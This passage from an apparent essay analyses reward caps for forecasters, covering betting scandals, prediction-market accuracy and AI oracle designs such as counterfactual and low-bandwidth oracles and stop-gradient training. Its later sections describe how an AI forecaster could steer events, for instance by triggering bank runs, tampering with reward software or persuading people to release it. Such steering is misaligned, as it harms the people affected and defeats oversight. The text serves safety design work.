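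The ban on parlays stops bettors from getting around the cap when they have fixed several pitches. Suppose they have fixed four, each at even odds. Four separate $200 bets would win $800, while a single $200 parlay on all four would win $3,000. If they have fixed only one of the four, the parlay wins no more on average than separate bets, because the other three pitches can still lose it.

The cap probably does make some schemes unprofitable. Prosecutors put the bettors' profit on that same pitch at about $19,000, according to Inquisitr. If that figure doesn't already account for the $14,000 in bribes, the group had only $5,000 to share. With a $200 cap, they would have needed 95 bets to make the same $19,000.

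But the bribes could also have been smaller. Front Office Sports' *MLB Caps Pitch-Level Prop Bets at $200 After Guardians Indictments* notes that the alleged winnings would be much harder to amass under the cap, but also that a $5,000 bribe was a tiny fraction of Clase's five-year, $20 million contract. The defense lawyers asked why the pitchers would risk such careers for a few thousand dollars. According to Inquisitr, the prosecutor answered that Clase wanted to be a hero to his friends. Someone trying to set a safe betting limit based on players' salaries would have guessed that bribing a star costs millions and set the limit far too high.

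The trial can't show whether the cap works, because all 20 pitches came before it. The players' union wanted to go further than the cap during the 2026 season. *The MLB Players Union Says the League Balked at Banning Player Props* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the union told three members of Congress it had proposed that the league join it in lobbying against in-game bets on players' performances. The proposal also covered event contracts, which trade on exchanges.

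Limits on single-pitch bets don't cover schemes that involve a player's performance over a whole game. In *Former National Basketball Association Players, Current Player Agent, and Three Other Individuals*, the same federal prosecutors announced charges against six people. They allege that defendants bribed a basketball player to manipulate his performance and placed fraudulent wagers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A bet on a player's whole game is harder to fix than a bet on one pitch, but its outcome can still depend mostly on one person, and a higher betting limit leaves more money to bribe that person.

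### From bettors to AI forecasters

These cases involve money and mostly human decisions, so they don't show how often an AI forecaster would try to influence outcomes. Even if all 821 suspected wallets belonged to manipulators, they were only about one in 300 of the wallets that traded the contract. The other traders may have lacked the money, the idea or the willingness. If copies of one AI model controlled most of the wallets, they would probably all have the same ideas and willingness, so almost none of them or almost all of them could try to influence the outcome.

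The results on averaging carry over better to AI traders, because a late push moves a 60-second average by a sixth as much whoever makes it. But averaging deterred the Bitcoin traders by making it expensive to move the outcome, and the newspaper's AI can publish a different forecast without spending anything. Suppose the newspaper scores the AI on the share of a hundred banks that suffer a run, rather than on one bank. If its forecast can frighten depositors at only one of them, it can change the share by at most one percentage point. An AI that cares only about its score may still take that small gain. And if the forecast frightens depositors at all hundred banks, averaging doesn't reduce the AI's influence at all.

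Steering by an AI could also be much harder to detect. Dai and colleagues had 16,073 rounds to study, along with months of Bitcoin trading from before the contract existed. But a particular bank run happens only once, and if an AI helped cause it by publishing a high forecast, the forecast would look accurate and there would be no earlier period to compare it with.

Developers who want to keep an AI's reward below the cost of steering an event would have to estimate that cost, and the Clase case suggests that they could easily overestimate it. An AI agent that can send messages could approach thousands of people who could influence the event, and it would need only one willing to help for a small payment or as a favor. The estimate should therefore start from the lowest price the AI could find, which may be far less than a typical person would charge.

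## The accuracy that limits give up

A reward small enough to make bribery unprofitable may also be too small to motivate a good forecast. Limits can reduce accuracy in three ways. Forecasters do less research when it earns them less. In a market, the best-informed traders can't bet enough to correct a wrong price. And an AI model learns less from training if a good forecast and a slightly worse one get the same reward.

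### How much research a capped payment can buy

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper scoring rule that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to do research when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. In their model, the forecaster either does the research or doesn't, and the incentive is the amount by which doing it raises the forecaster's expected score.

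They prove that on a yes-or-no question, no proper rule can make research worth more to the forecaster than half the maximum payment. If the newspaper pays at most $1,000, the ceiling is $500, and reaching it requires an event that starts at 50% and research that settles it completely. For an event with a 1% chance, the ceiling from their formula is $10.

The best rule has a V-shaped honest-score curve, with its two straight lines meeting at the prior, the chance everybody assigns to the event before any research. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) describes the same rule as a choice between two bets. If the prior chance of a bank run is 20%, the forecaster can choose a bet that pays $1 if the run happens or one that pays 25 cents if it doesn't. Both bets are worth 20 cents to someone who knows nothing more, so any evidence that favors one of them raises the forecaster's expected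 payoff.

With a prior of 50%, the V-shaped rule pays $1 for a forecast on the right side of 50%. It rewards research much more than the Brier score does, especially when the research yields only weak evidence.

| What research does to a 50% belief | Value under Brier | Value under the V-shaped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moves it to 40% or 60% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Moves it to 20% or 80% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Settles the question | 0.25 | 0.50 |

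In the earlier three-option example, $9 of research moved a belief from 50% to 80% or 20%. To be worth its cost, that research needed a reward of at least $100 under the Brier rule, but $30 is enough under the V-shaped rule.

The first row is the worst case for the Brier score. Li and colleagues prove that if the best rule makes research worth c, the Brier score makes it worth at least c², and sometimes only c². The Brier score's advantage is that it can be used without knowing the prior, and no other rule that works without the prior can guarantee more than 32 times what the Brier score guarantees.

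The V-shaped rule stops rewarding research once the forecaster's belief is clearly on one side of the prior. Someone who has reached 80% gains nothing from further research that would move the belief to 70% or 90%, because neither result would change the bet. Under the Brier score, the same research would raise the expected score by 0.01. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* finds a related problem with research that continues over time, which is that the rule that motivates a forecaster best at one moment is not the best rule for an earlier moment. Readers also lose detail, since the bet reveals only which side of the prior the forecaster is on. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule makes honest probabilities the unique best report, but a small amount of the Brier score gives the forecaster only a weak incentive to make those probabilities accurate.

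### Does the better rule also pay more for steering?

Turning a coin flip into a certainty before forecasting is worth 0.50 under the V-shaped rule and 0.25 under Brier. Whether this matters depends on what steering costs. In the three-option example, where $1,000 of steering raised the event's chance to 95%, honest research was the best plan under Brier for rewards between $100 and about $8,809. Under the V-shaped rule, the range is $30 to about $6,607, so the upper limit is lower, but the newspaper can buy the research with a much smaller reward. Some safe reward exists under the V-shaped rule as long as steering costs more than $13.50, compared with $20.25 under Brier.

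Unlikely events need more care. The table shows what a forecaster gains when the prior chance of a run is 20%.

| Rule | Learning the outcome | Causing the run | Preventing the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| V-shaped, as two bets | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| V-shaped, plus 75 cents whenever no run happens | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the rule is written as two bets, a forecaster earns four times as much for causing the run as for finding out about it. Paying an extra 75 cents whenever there is no run, whichever bet the forecaster took, removes this imbalance. Like the newspaper's earlier deduction for runs, the addition doesn't change the incentive for honesty, and no payment exceeds $1. A developer who copied the two bets without this correction would give the forecaster an incentive to do research, but also a large reward for bank failures.

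No such adjustment helps when the forecaster acts after forecasting. An engineer who honestly forecasts a 51% chance of an on-time launch would gain about 0.01 under the Brier score by making sure the launch is on time, but 0.49 under the V-shaped rule.

The rule also fails if readers respond to the forecast. In Chan's drift example, the underlying chance is 70%, but the forecaster announces 100% because all forecasts above 50% get the same score and the highest one moves the event's probability most. Mixing in the Brier score doesn't change this unless it makes up more than half of the mixture. The V-shaped rule therefore best suits forecasters who can influence neither the event nor the readers, but those forecasters have the least need for a limit on their stakes.

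A cap on the total reward for many questions raises the same conflict. Li and colleagues show that scoring every question separately and averaging can waste most of the incentive, and that it can be far better to let the forecaster do the research, choose one question and be scored only on that. Suppose ten questions all start at 50%, the total payment can't exceed $1,000, and a day's research has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the answer to each question. If each question pays up to $100, the research is worth $50. If the forecaster can put the whole $1,000 on one question, the research is worth about $326. But fixing the outcome of a single question is then worth $500 instead of $50, so the reward for steering has grown more than the reward for research.

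### Research in small steps

Li and colleagues assume that a forecaster does either all of the research or none of it. Often a forecaster can choose how much to do, and a smaller reward then reduces accuracy less than one might expect.

Suppose a forecaster must state the chance that the next part from a new machine will be faulty. At the start, every fault rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, and testing a part costs $1. After n tests, the average squared error in the forecast is 1/(6(n + 2)). A forecaster who earns b dollars times the Brier reward, and decides in advance how many tests to run, does best with about √(b/6) − 2 tests.

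| b | Parts tested | Typical error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 127 | 3.6 points |
| $10,000 | 39 | 6.4 points |
| $1,000 | 11 | 11.3 points |
| $100 | 2 | 20.4 points |

The reward in each row is a tenth of the reward in the row above. The gain from sabotaging the next part also falls to a tenth, but the typical error grows by a factor of only about 1.8, because the forecaster learns most from its first tests and gives those up last. This favors reward caps, provided that useful research can be bought in small amounts. If the smallest useful study costs $400, a cap set slightly too low eliminates the research altogether.

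Li and colleagues note that Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg worked out the best scoring rules for a forecaster who buys tests like these, as the price of a test approaches zero. One more test is worth roughly the curvature of the rule's honest-score curve multiplied by p(1 − p), divided by twice the square of the number of tests already done. The forecaster stops when that value falls below the price of a test. Under the Brier score, it therefore buys only about a fifth as many tests for an event near 1% as for one near 50%, while under the logarithmic score it buys the same number for both. A clipped rule has no curvature beyond the clipping point, so the forecaster buys no tests there.

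### PredictIt and the uncapped exchanges in 2024

A position limit can make a market less accurate even if every trader's research stays the same, because it restricts how far a well-informed trader can move the price. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, argue that this happened at PredictIt, where the limit was $850 per contract. They compared daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential race from October 7 to November 5 using the Brier score, where lower is better. PredictIt scored 0.219. Four markets without such a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

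Their explanation starts with a simple model in which the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each trader bets. Suppose a hundred casual traders bet $850 each and believe a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, while one expert with $1 million to bet believes the chance is 60%. Without a limit, the price is about 59 cents. If the expert can bet only $850, the price is 50.1 cents.

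Trading records from Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket fit this account. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi users who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost. Traders with more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets, weighted by money, had no detectable relationship to the politics of the places where they lived. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Donald Trump and registered Democrats 36%. The comparison covers only 239 traders, but it suggests that personal loyalties had more influence where nobody could bet much. *Literature Readings*, an anonymous guide to prediction-market research, summarises a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that classed about 3% as skilled and attributed to them most of the movement of prices towards the truth.

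The accuracy scores are much weaker evidence than the trading records. There were thirty days of forecasts but only one election, so whoever gave Trump the highest chance was bound to get the best score. Squaring each average forecast gives roughly the score it would have received if he had lost.

| Forecaster | Average chance given to Trump | Actual score | Approximate score if Trump had lost |
|---|---|---|---|
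| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.35 |
| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 | 0.33 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Poll-based models | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 | 0.25–0.26 |

The order reverses completely. If Trump's true chance was 57%, it would take about 2,450 independent elections to distinguish, at two standard errors, a forecaster who always says 57% from one who always says 53%. Polymarket's lead is especially hard to interpret because one trader built a position of more than $30 million on Trump there during those weeks. That trader may have been well informed or just lucky, and Polymarket's score would have been the same either way.

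State contests add a little evidence. PredictIt scored 0.193 on Georgia and Wisconsin, against 0.182 for Kalshi on the same days, and 0.119 against 0.117 on the Arizona and Ohio Senate races. The scores are close, and the results all came from the same national swing. PredictIt also charged high fees, which could distort prices even without a limit. According to Crane and Strumpf, its fees and limits together kept contracts on near-certain winners below their proper price in 2020. Eric Zitzewitz studied the limit's effect on prices in a 2026 working paper, *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency*.

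Removing a limit doesn't guarantee that people will bet more. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the election, and they drew only $236,000 in total. FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than the contract prices, scoring 0.192 against 0.241 (lower is better). In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) find that Kalshi's prices are informative but show a favorite–longshot bias, meaning that contracts on unlikely events are overpriced.

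The trader with the most money is not always the best informed. If the trader with $1 million in the example wrongly believed that the chance was 40%, the price would fall to about 41 cents. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets with one rich, biased trader, who moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of the market's money. Other traders eventually corrected the price, but more slowly if they tended to follow the price themselves. A position limit restrains biased traders like this one as well as experts, so its effect on accuracy depends on which are more common.

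### A study that ranked PredictIt first

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 markets on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the campaign. According to *Literature Readings*, they counted 93% of PredictIt's markets as accurate, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. PredictIt had the tightest limit of these three and the highest share of accurate markets, apparently the opposite of what Crane and Strumpf found.

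Both results can be correct, because one study compared forecasts of the same race and the other compared whole exchanges, which listed different questions. Suppose two exchanges are equally skilled, and on each the favorite wins 95% of safe contests and 60% of close ones. If 90% of one exchange's contracts are on safe contests, it will be right about 92% of the time. If only 30% of the other's are, it will be right about 71% of the time. The choice of questions also has a large effect in Crane and Strumpf's figures. Kalshi scored 0.041 across all its state presidential contracts and 0.182 on the seven battleground states. Counting right and wrong calls also leaves out confidence, since a price of 51 cents counts as much as one of 99.

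Heavier trading could also make prices less accurate. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* quotes research suggesting that attention and speculation lead traders to overreact to news, after which prices swing back. A position limit might dampen the first swing, but it would also restrict the traders who profit by correcting it. To isolate the limit's effect, an exchange would have to list the same contracts twice, with and without the limit, for many unrelated events.

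### Accurate markets with little at stake

The University of Iowa runs the Iowa Electronic Markets for research and lets each trader invest at most $500. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) cites two studies in which these markets predicted elections better than polls did. The usual explanation is that a small group of active, unbiased traders set the prices, which is also how Crane and Strumpf explain Kalshi's accuracy. So a limit doesn't always prevent such a group from setting prices.

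One reason may be that an expert's influence on the price depends on how much the expert can bet relative to everyone else. If the hundred casual traders in the earlier example bet $10 each instead of $850, an expert limited to $850 would raise the price from 50 to about 55 cents. A $500 limit may therefore do little harm to accuracy in a market of students with $20 each, but a great deal in a market that the whole country is watching.

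Iowa has also had bad results. *Literature Readings* reports that in late September 2024 its prices implied an 85.7% chance that the Democrats would win the popular vote, but they lost it. Like PredictIt's score, this result comes from one election and proves little against small stakes.

Smart and colleagues note that much of the evidence for the accuracy of prediction markets comes from exchanges with strict limits, including Iowa and PredictIt (whose limit had risen to $3,500 by 2025). That record is a good argument for capped markets. People who cite it in favor of exchanges that accept bets of millions of dollars assume that the accuracy carries over. Some older evidence does suggest that markets with large stakes can be accurate. Crane and Strumpf describe New York's election betting between 1884 and 1940, when individuals openly bet $10,000, about $400,000 in today's money. The market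 favorite won every presidential election but one.

Prediction markets can work without real money. In 2004, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a play-money market with a real-money one on 208 American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy. Football fans follow the sport anyway, so they didn't need to be paid to learn about it.

Companies' internal markets have the same advantage. Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied three firms that offered their employees very little for trading. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on raffle prizes, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Ford gave out a few $100 gift cards. Koch Industries offered no prizes but publicised the names of its best traders.

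All three markets beat the forecasts of the firms' own experts. Ford's prices predicted weekly car sales with a 25% lower mean squared error than its official forecaster, although a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. At Koch, where participants could not win money, 57 of the 58 invited employees took part and made an average of 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford. Prices at Google and Ford were initially too optimistic about the company's own projects. More experienced and more successful traders bet against this optimism, and at Google it disappeared over time. Ford's market on possible new car features ended too soon for the optimism to disappear. It gave features with mixed support among employees a substantial chance of passing a focus-group test, but none appears to have passed.

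Small stakes were enough in these firms because employees had already learned the relevant information in their paid jobs. An engineer who knows that a project is late needs only a small incentive to say so, while an outsider who would have to spend a month finding out needs a month's pay. *Building the truth machine* cautions against judging markets by how much people trade. It notes that a market may be quiet because its price is already right, and that markets with as few as 20 to 60 participants have forecast well.

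### What a limited reward teaches a model

In training, a developer uses the reward to tell better forecasts from worse ones. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a model answers 70% on one attempt and 60% on another. Under the Brier reward, the 70% answer scores 0.07 more if the event happens and 0.13 less if it doesn't, for an average advantage of 0.01. The developer needs about 336 such questions to detect this advantage at two standard errors. Dividing the reward by a thousand shrinks the advantage and the noise equally, so the number is still 336. The smaller reward is therefore just as informative, and the developer can make up for its size with larger adjustments to the model.

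Changing the shape of the reward can destroy information. The table gives the average advantage of the correct answer over a slightly wrong one.

| Reward | 70% instead of 60%, when 70% is right | 1% instead of 3%, when 1% is right |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0216 | 0.0092 |
| Logarithmic, forecasts clipped to 5–95% | 0.0216 | 0 |
| V-shaped, with its kink at 50% | 0 | 0 |

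More training data won't help where the table's entry is zero. The Brier reward distinguishes 1% from 3%, but the advantage is a twenty-fifth of the one in the middle column, so a model trained on both kinds of question together will learn mostly about events near 50%. Under the logarithmic reward, the two advantages differ by a factor of only 2.3.

Turtel and colleagues found nearly equal squared errors after training with the Brier and logarithmic rewards. This is little evidence of how the rewards compare on rare events, because squared error barely changes when a forecast moves from 1% to 3%. A developer who needs good forecasts of bank runs or dam failures should test the model separately on unlikely events, with a logarithmic score and a very large number of questions.

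### An AI that needs no payment

A model doesn't need to earn a living, so if its score is its only objective, it will do as much research as its computing limit allows, however small the reward. A small reward can reduce research when developers subtract a penalty for computing time, as they might to keep the model from searching for hours. The model then does a search only if the likely improvement in its score is large enough to justify it, as with the forecaster and the machine parts.

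Developers can solve this by paying for the research separately. In the three-option example, when steering cost only $10, any reward large enough to cover $9 of research also made steering worthwhile. If the newspaper pays the $9 itself, research beats doing nothing at any positive reward, and it beats steering at any reward below about $89. This is harder to do with people, because a consultant could take the $9 and do nothing, whereas a developer can see which searches a model ran. The model must still bear the full cost of anything it does outside the research, such as sending messages or moving money.

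Position limits reduce accuracy only when the AI trades. A newspaper that combines several models' forecasts can give the most accurate model extra weight without letting it bet more. Experience with people suggests that this works. *Literature Readings* reports that in a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, small groups of elite forecasters outperformed larger, less select crowds, and markets had no statistically significant advantage over polls of forecasters. But the extra weight is also a reward. A model that wants to influence readers could build up its record by steering the outcomes of easy questions, then use the weight it earned on the question it cares about. A cap on its score wouldn't limit that incentive, so the newspaper should base the weights on events that the models can't affect.

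## Oracle designs that pay nothing when the forecast can matter

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, discusses how to control an oracle AI, a system that can only answer questions. Such a system can't steer events by expensive means such as bribing a bank clerk or buying contracts. But the newspaper's AI can still start a bank run by printing a frightening number, and shrinking its reward doesn't prevent this. Several designs therefore change which answers earn a reward, or what the reward measures, rather than its size.

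### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle". For the newspaper, it would work like this:

1. The newspaper asks for the chance of a run, and the AI answers.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Suppose it hides 1% of answers.
3. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does anyone read the answer.
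4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. Software waits to see whether a run happens and then pays the AI according to a proper scoring rule.

The AI can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden, so it gains nothing by frightening depositors. Because it doesn't know whether its answer will be published, it does best by giving the chance of a run in a world where nobody reads the answer. In Chan's drift example, where an ordinary Brier reward led the forecaster to announce 80%, this oracle announces the underlying 70%. That is also the fixed point, so the forecast is still correct when people read it.

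An oracle trained only on predictions that nobody sees can be wrong when its predictions are published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. If investors saw it, a company's profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions remained wrong, because a prediction that is exactly right when hidden is 23% too low when investors see it. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true for this company.

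Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the design's answer knows they aren't in the world it describes. But when the answer is a warning, that world may be the one the reader wants to hear about. In the epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster with a Brier reward announced 50%, which was too low to trigger social distancing, and the outbreak happened. A counterfactual oracle would announce 100%, because officials who see no forecast do nothing, and its warning would prevent the outbreak. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about questions on future risks, where the best predictions are the ones that make themselves false.

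### What hiding answers costs

If the newspaper hides 1% of answers, it can score about one answer in every 100. Telling a correct 70% forecast from a slightly wrong 60% one took about 336 scored answers under the Brier reward, so the newspaper would now have to ask about 33,600 questions. At 20 questions a day, that would take more than four and a half years. Hiding 10% of answers would cut the time to about six months, but readers would miss one forecast in ten.

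The newspaper must also not repeat a question after the draw hides its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the question to a second oracle. The first oracle might expect this, and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect that operators would be tempted to ask again anyway, perhaps in different words. An answer to a related question could leak the same information. The newspaper could reduce the leak by hiding the answers to all its questions about one bank together, since Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward formula allows one draw to cover many questions.

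A missing forecast can itself affect events. If the newspaper prints a number every morning, depositors may panic on the morning it prints none. Rubi and Johannes suggest imagining a simpler forecaster in the oracle's place. The newspaper could put this into practice by printing a standard figure, such as 20%, whenever it hides the AI's answer. In the bank example, a published 20% makes the chance of a run 15.8%, so the AI would learn to answer 15.8%. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning, so no real answers need to be hidden. That saves the 100 questions, but nobody can then check against a real outcome whether the AI has imagined the unread world correctly.

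Several counterfactual oracles can undo one another's protection. Suppose two newspapers each have one, and depositors react to whichever forecast they see. When the first newspaper hides its forecast, depositors will almost certainly still read the second newspaper's, so the first AI predicts the world that the second forecast creates. The second AI likewise predicts the world that the first forecast creates. If one forecasts 65%, the other's best answer is 66%, and repeating this reasoning raises the forecasts towards the fixed point at 90%. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem with two AI companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices.

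### When the oracle can act, or cares about the outcome

Hiding answers does not protect against an AI that can also influence events by other means. In the earlier three-option example, honest research was the best plan for rewards between $100 and about $8,809. If the AI gets paid for only 1% of its answers, both limits rise a hundredfold, to $10,000 and about $880,900, so a reward cap is as useful as before. The software that pays the reward also needs protection, since an AI able to tamper with it could collect the full reward for any hidden answer.

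A cap does harm if the AI cares what happens to the bank. Under an ordinary Brier reward with stake b, an AI with an outside benefit of u per unit of exaggeration overstated the chance by u/(2b). Now 99% of its answers reach readers and only the other 1% are scored, so the overstatement is 99 times as large. With u at 10 and b at $1,000, it grows from half a percentage point to 49.5 points. The newspaper can bring it back to half a point by making b 99 times larger. Published answers earn nothing however large b is, so the larger stake doesn't tempt the AI to steer events by publishing. The overseer's dilemma was that a high stake encouraged steering and a low one encouraged shading. Under this design, a high stake encourages steering only if the AI can act outside its answers.

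The design also works only if the oracle maximizes its reward on the current question alone. If it maximizes its total reward over many questions, it can still gain from a published answer, because that answer may lead the newspaper to ask easier questions later.

### Short answers from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the AI can say. The developers write a list of permitted answers and leave out any that could be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind a highly intelligent AI that could persuade people to release it, which would be hard to do if it could only answer "yes" or "no".

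Limiting the length of the answer makes a single probability only slightly less accurate. A limit of five bits allows 32 different answers, enough for forecasts about 3 percentage points apart. Rounding to the nearest one lowers the expected Brier reward by at most 0.0003, although the developers would have to space the answers more closely near 0% and 100% to distinguish rare events from one another. Readers lose more from the missing explanation, since a regulator told only "84%" can't check the reasoning.

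Short answers that are safe separately may not be safe when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits to specify. If two oracles supply five bits each, and nobody can check either half separately, the combined answer could spell out a dangerous message. The developers therefore have to reward and shut down one oracle before they start the next.

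The design does almost nothing about the bank run, because the AI can start one even when the list contains only the fixed points 10% and 90%. The newspaper could delete every forecast above 20%, but then the AI could never warn anyone about a failing bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise the problem and advise against questions where the AI can make an unlikely answer likely by giving it. They recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. Those questions don't need a reward cap to guard against the answer's influence, and a cap doesn't help with the others, because the AI can choose any forecast on the list without losing reward.

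### Training on questions already resolved

Developers can avoid rewarding influence during training by using only questions whose outcomes already exist, as Ye and colleagues did with old Polymarket events. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering events, whatever the stake, and developers can score every answer. This is far more efficient than hiding the forecaster's answers to live questions.

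One model might always state its honest estimate, while another states whatever number will earn the highest expected score. On past events they give identical answers, because the rule is proper and the forecast can't matter, so training never favors one over the other. The difficulty comes after training, when the newspaper publishes their forecasts. The honest model then looks for a number that will still be right after publication, while the other forecasts a run with 100% probability. Hudson lists this kind of generalisation among four ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence without being trained to.

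Rubi and Johannes argue that training is more likely to produce the honest model because it is simpler. Both models have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximising one also needs a calculation that never improves its results in training. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a test. They also point out that past questions can't distinguish a model that aims to give accurate forecasts at the time from one that aims for its forecasts to turn out right. Given a chance to act later, the second kind would try to make its old forecasts come true. Answers that the newspaper hides at random are better evidence on this point than past events, because they come from situations where the forecast would normally have mattered.

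The most developed proposal of this type is Scientist AI, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It would train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never let the effects of the predictor's published answers influence training or the choice of the next predictor. The data would record most text as somebody's claim rather than as fact, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Before an answer is released, a separate check would use the predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause harm.

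Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, that few predictors make such errors, and that nothing in the training favours those that do. This argument is stronger for a long, complicated plot than for the bank example, where the AI may only need to exaggerate one number and understate the danger when asked about releasing it. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the paper specifies what the data-labelling system must do but doesn't provide one.

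A newspaper can also accidentally restore the old incentive if it tries several models on live, published forecasts and keeps the one with the best average score. In the bank example, a model that forecasts 100% outscores one that truthfully forecasts 10% by 0.036 per question, and about 340 forecasts from each would be enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. In the drift example, the advantage is only 0.005, and detecting it would take about 17,000 forecasts from each. The newspaper would therefore select models that cause bank runs long before it selected ones that exaggerate slightly. Capping the score doesn't help, because the same model still comes first. The newspaper should instead compare models on past questions or hidden answers.

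### Learning that takes the outcome as given

Some developers will want to train on live questions with published answers, if only because the world changes. Whether this teaches the forecaster to steer events depends on how the training method uses the score.

After an outcome arrives, a developer can treat it as fixed and calculate whether a slightly higher forecast would have scored better. Alternatively, the developer can let the model try different forecasts, score each one, and make the high-scoring ones more common. The model then also learns from any effect its forecasts have on the event. The table shows the pressure each method puts on the forecast in the drift example, with an underlying chance of 70%, an influence of 0.25 and the Brier reward. Positive numbers mean upward pressure.

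| Forecast | Chance it produces | Push with the outcome as given | Extra push from changing the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.5% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 70.0% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 72.5% | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 75.0% | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

A method that uses only the third column settles at 70%, the fixed point, while one that uses the total settles at 80%. Shrinking the reward changes neither figure. Oesterheld and colleagues call the first method a stop-gradient objective, after the software command that makes a training program ignore one route by which a change could affect the result.

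Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, use the total. So does Q-learning, in which a model learns how much reward each possible forecast tends to get and then picks the best. This matters because developers usually use policy gradients to train language models to forecast. They largely have to, because the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a number, and nobody can change a word by a small amount and calculate the effect.

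The newspaper could instead publish one answer, have the model write eight more that nobody sees, and train only on those eight. They are scored against an outcome they didn't influence, so the model learns to predict events rather than influence them. This gives the newspaper eight usable answers per question, although all eight share a single outcome. With the counterfactual oracle, only one answer in a hundred is usable. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a related technique, decoupled gradients, for cases where they can't differentiate the score directly.

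No-regret learning can also treat the outcome as given. A forecaster's regret is the difference between its total score and that of the best alternative forecaster, and a no-regret method makes the average regret per question shrink to zero. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the alternative forecaster knows how each published forecast changed the chances, but is scored on the events that actually followed. In the drift example, someone who announces 80% therefore scores 0.0056 worse on every question than a rival who says 72.5%, so their total regret keeps growing. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, average regret goes to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. If each alternative forecast were instead scored on the outcome it would have caused, a forecaster who said 70% would score worse than one who said 80%, and forecasters trained this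 way would learn to steer outcomes.

These methods make forecasts honest, but they don't ensure good outcomes. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts at 65% and keeps retraining ends up near 90%, as the market of small traders did, while one that starts at 50% ends up near 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that an outer training loop judged by total score can bring steering back.

A capable AI might notice that it can choose among several honest answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this worry about even a purely predictive system. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the AI report a range, calculated by a rule fixed in advance. Under a mild assumption, the range runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated asking would lead to. If the chance of a bank run is 20% with no forecast and the fixed point is 10%, the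 AI would report 10% to 20%. However, the AI must know how depositors would react to a range, and scoring rules do not reward honest ranges well, so developers would have to calculate the answer from a predictor they already trust.

### Separate forecasts for each decision

A forecast often affects the event only because someone makes a decision after reading it. In that case, the AI can give a separate forecast for each possible decision. In the epidemic example, no single number is right, but "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is right whatever the officials do.

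Boeken and colleagues show that this is possible only if the forecast has no further effect on the event once the decision is known. The condition holds when officials use a forecast to decide whether to close schools and the public never sees it. It doesn't hold when a regulator is deciding whether to guarantee a bank's deposits and depositors can read the forecast in the newspaper, since "90% even with a guarantee" might itself scare them.

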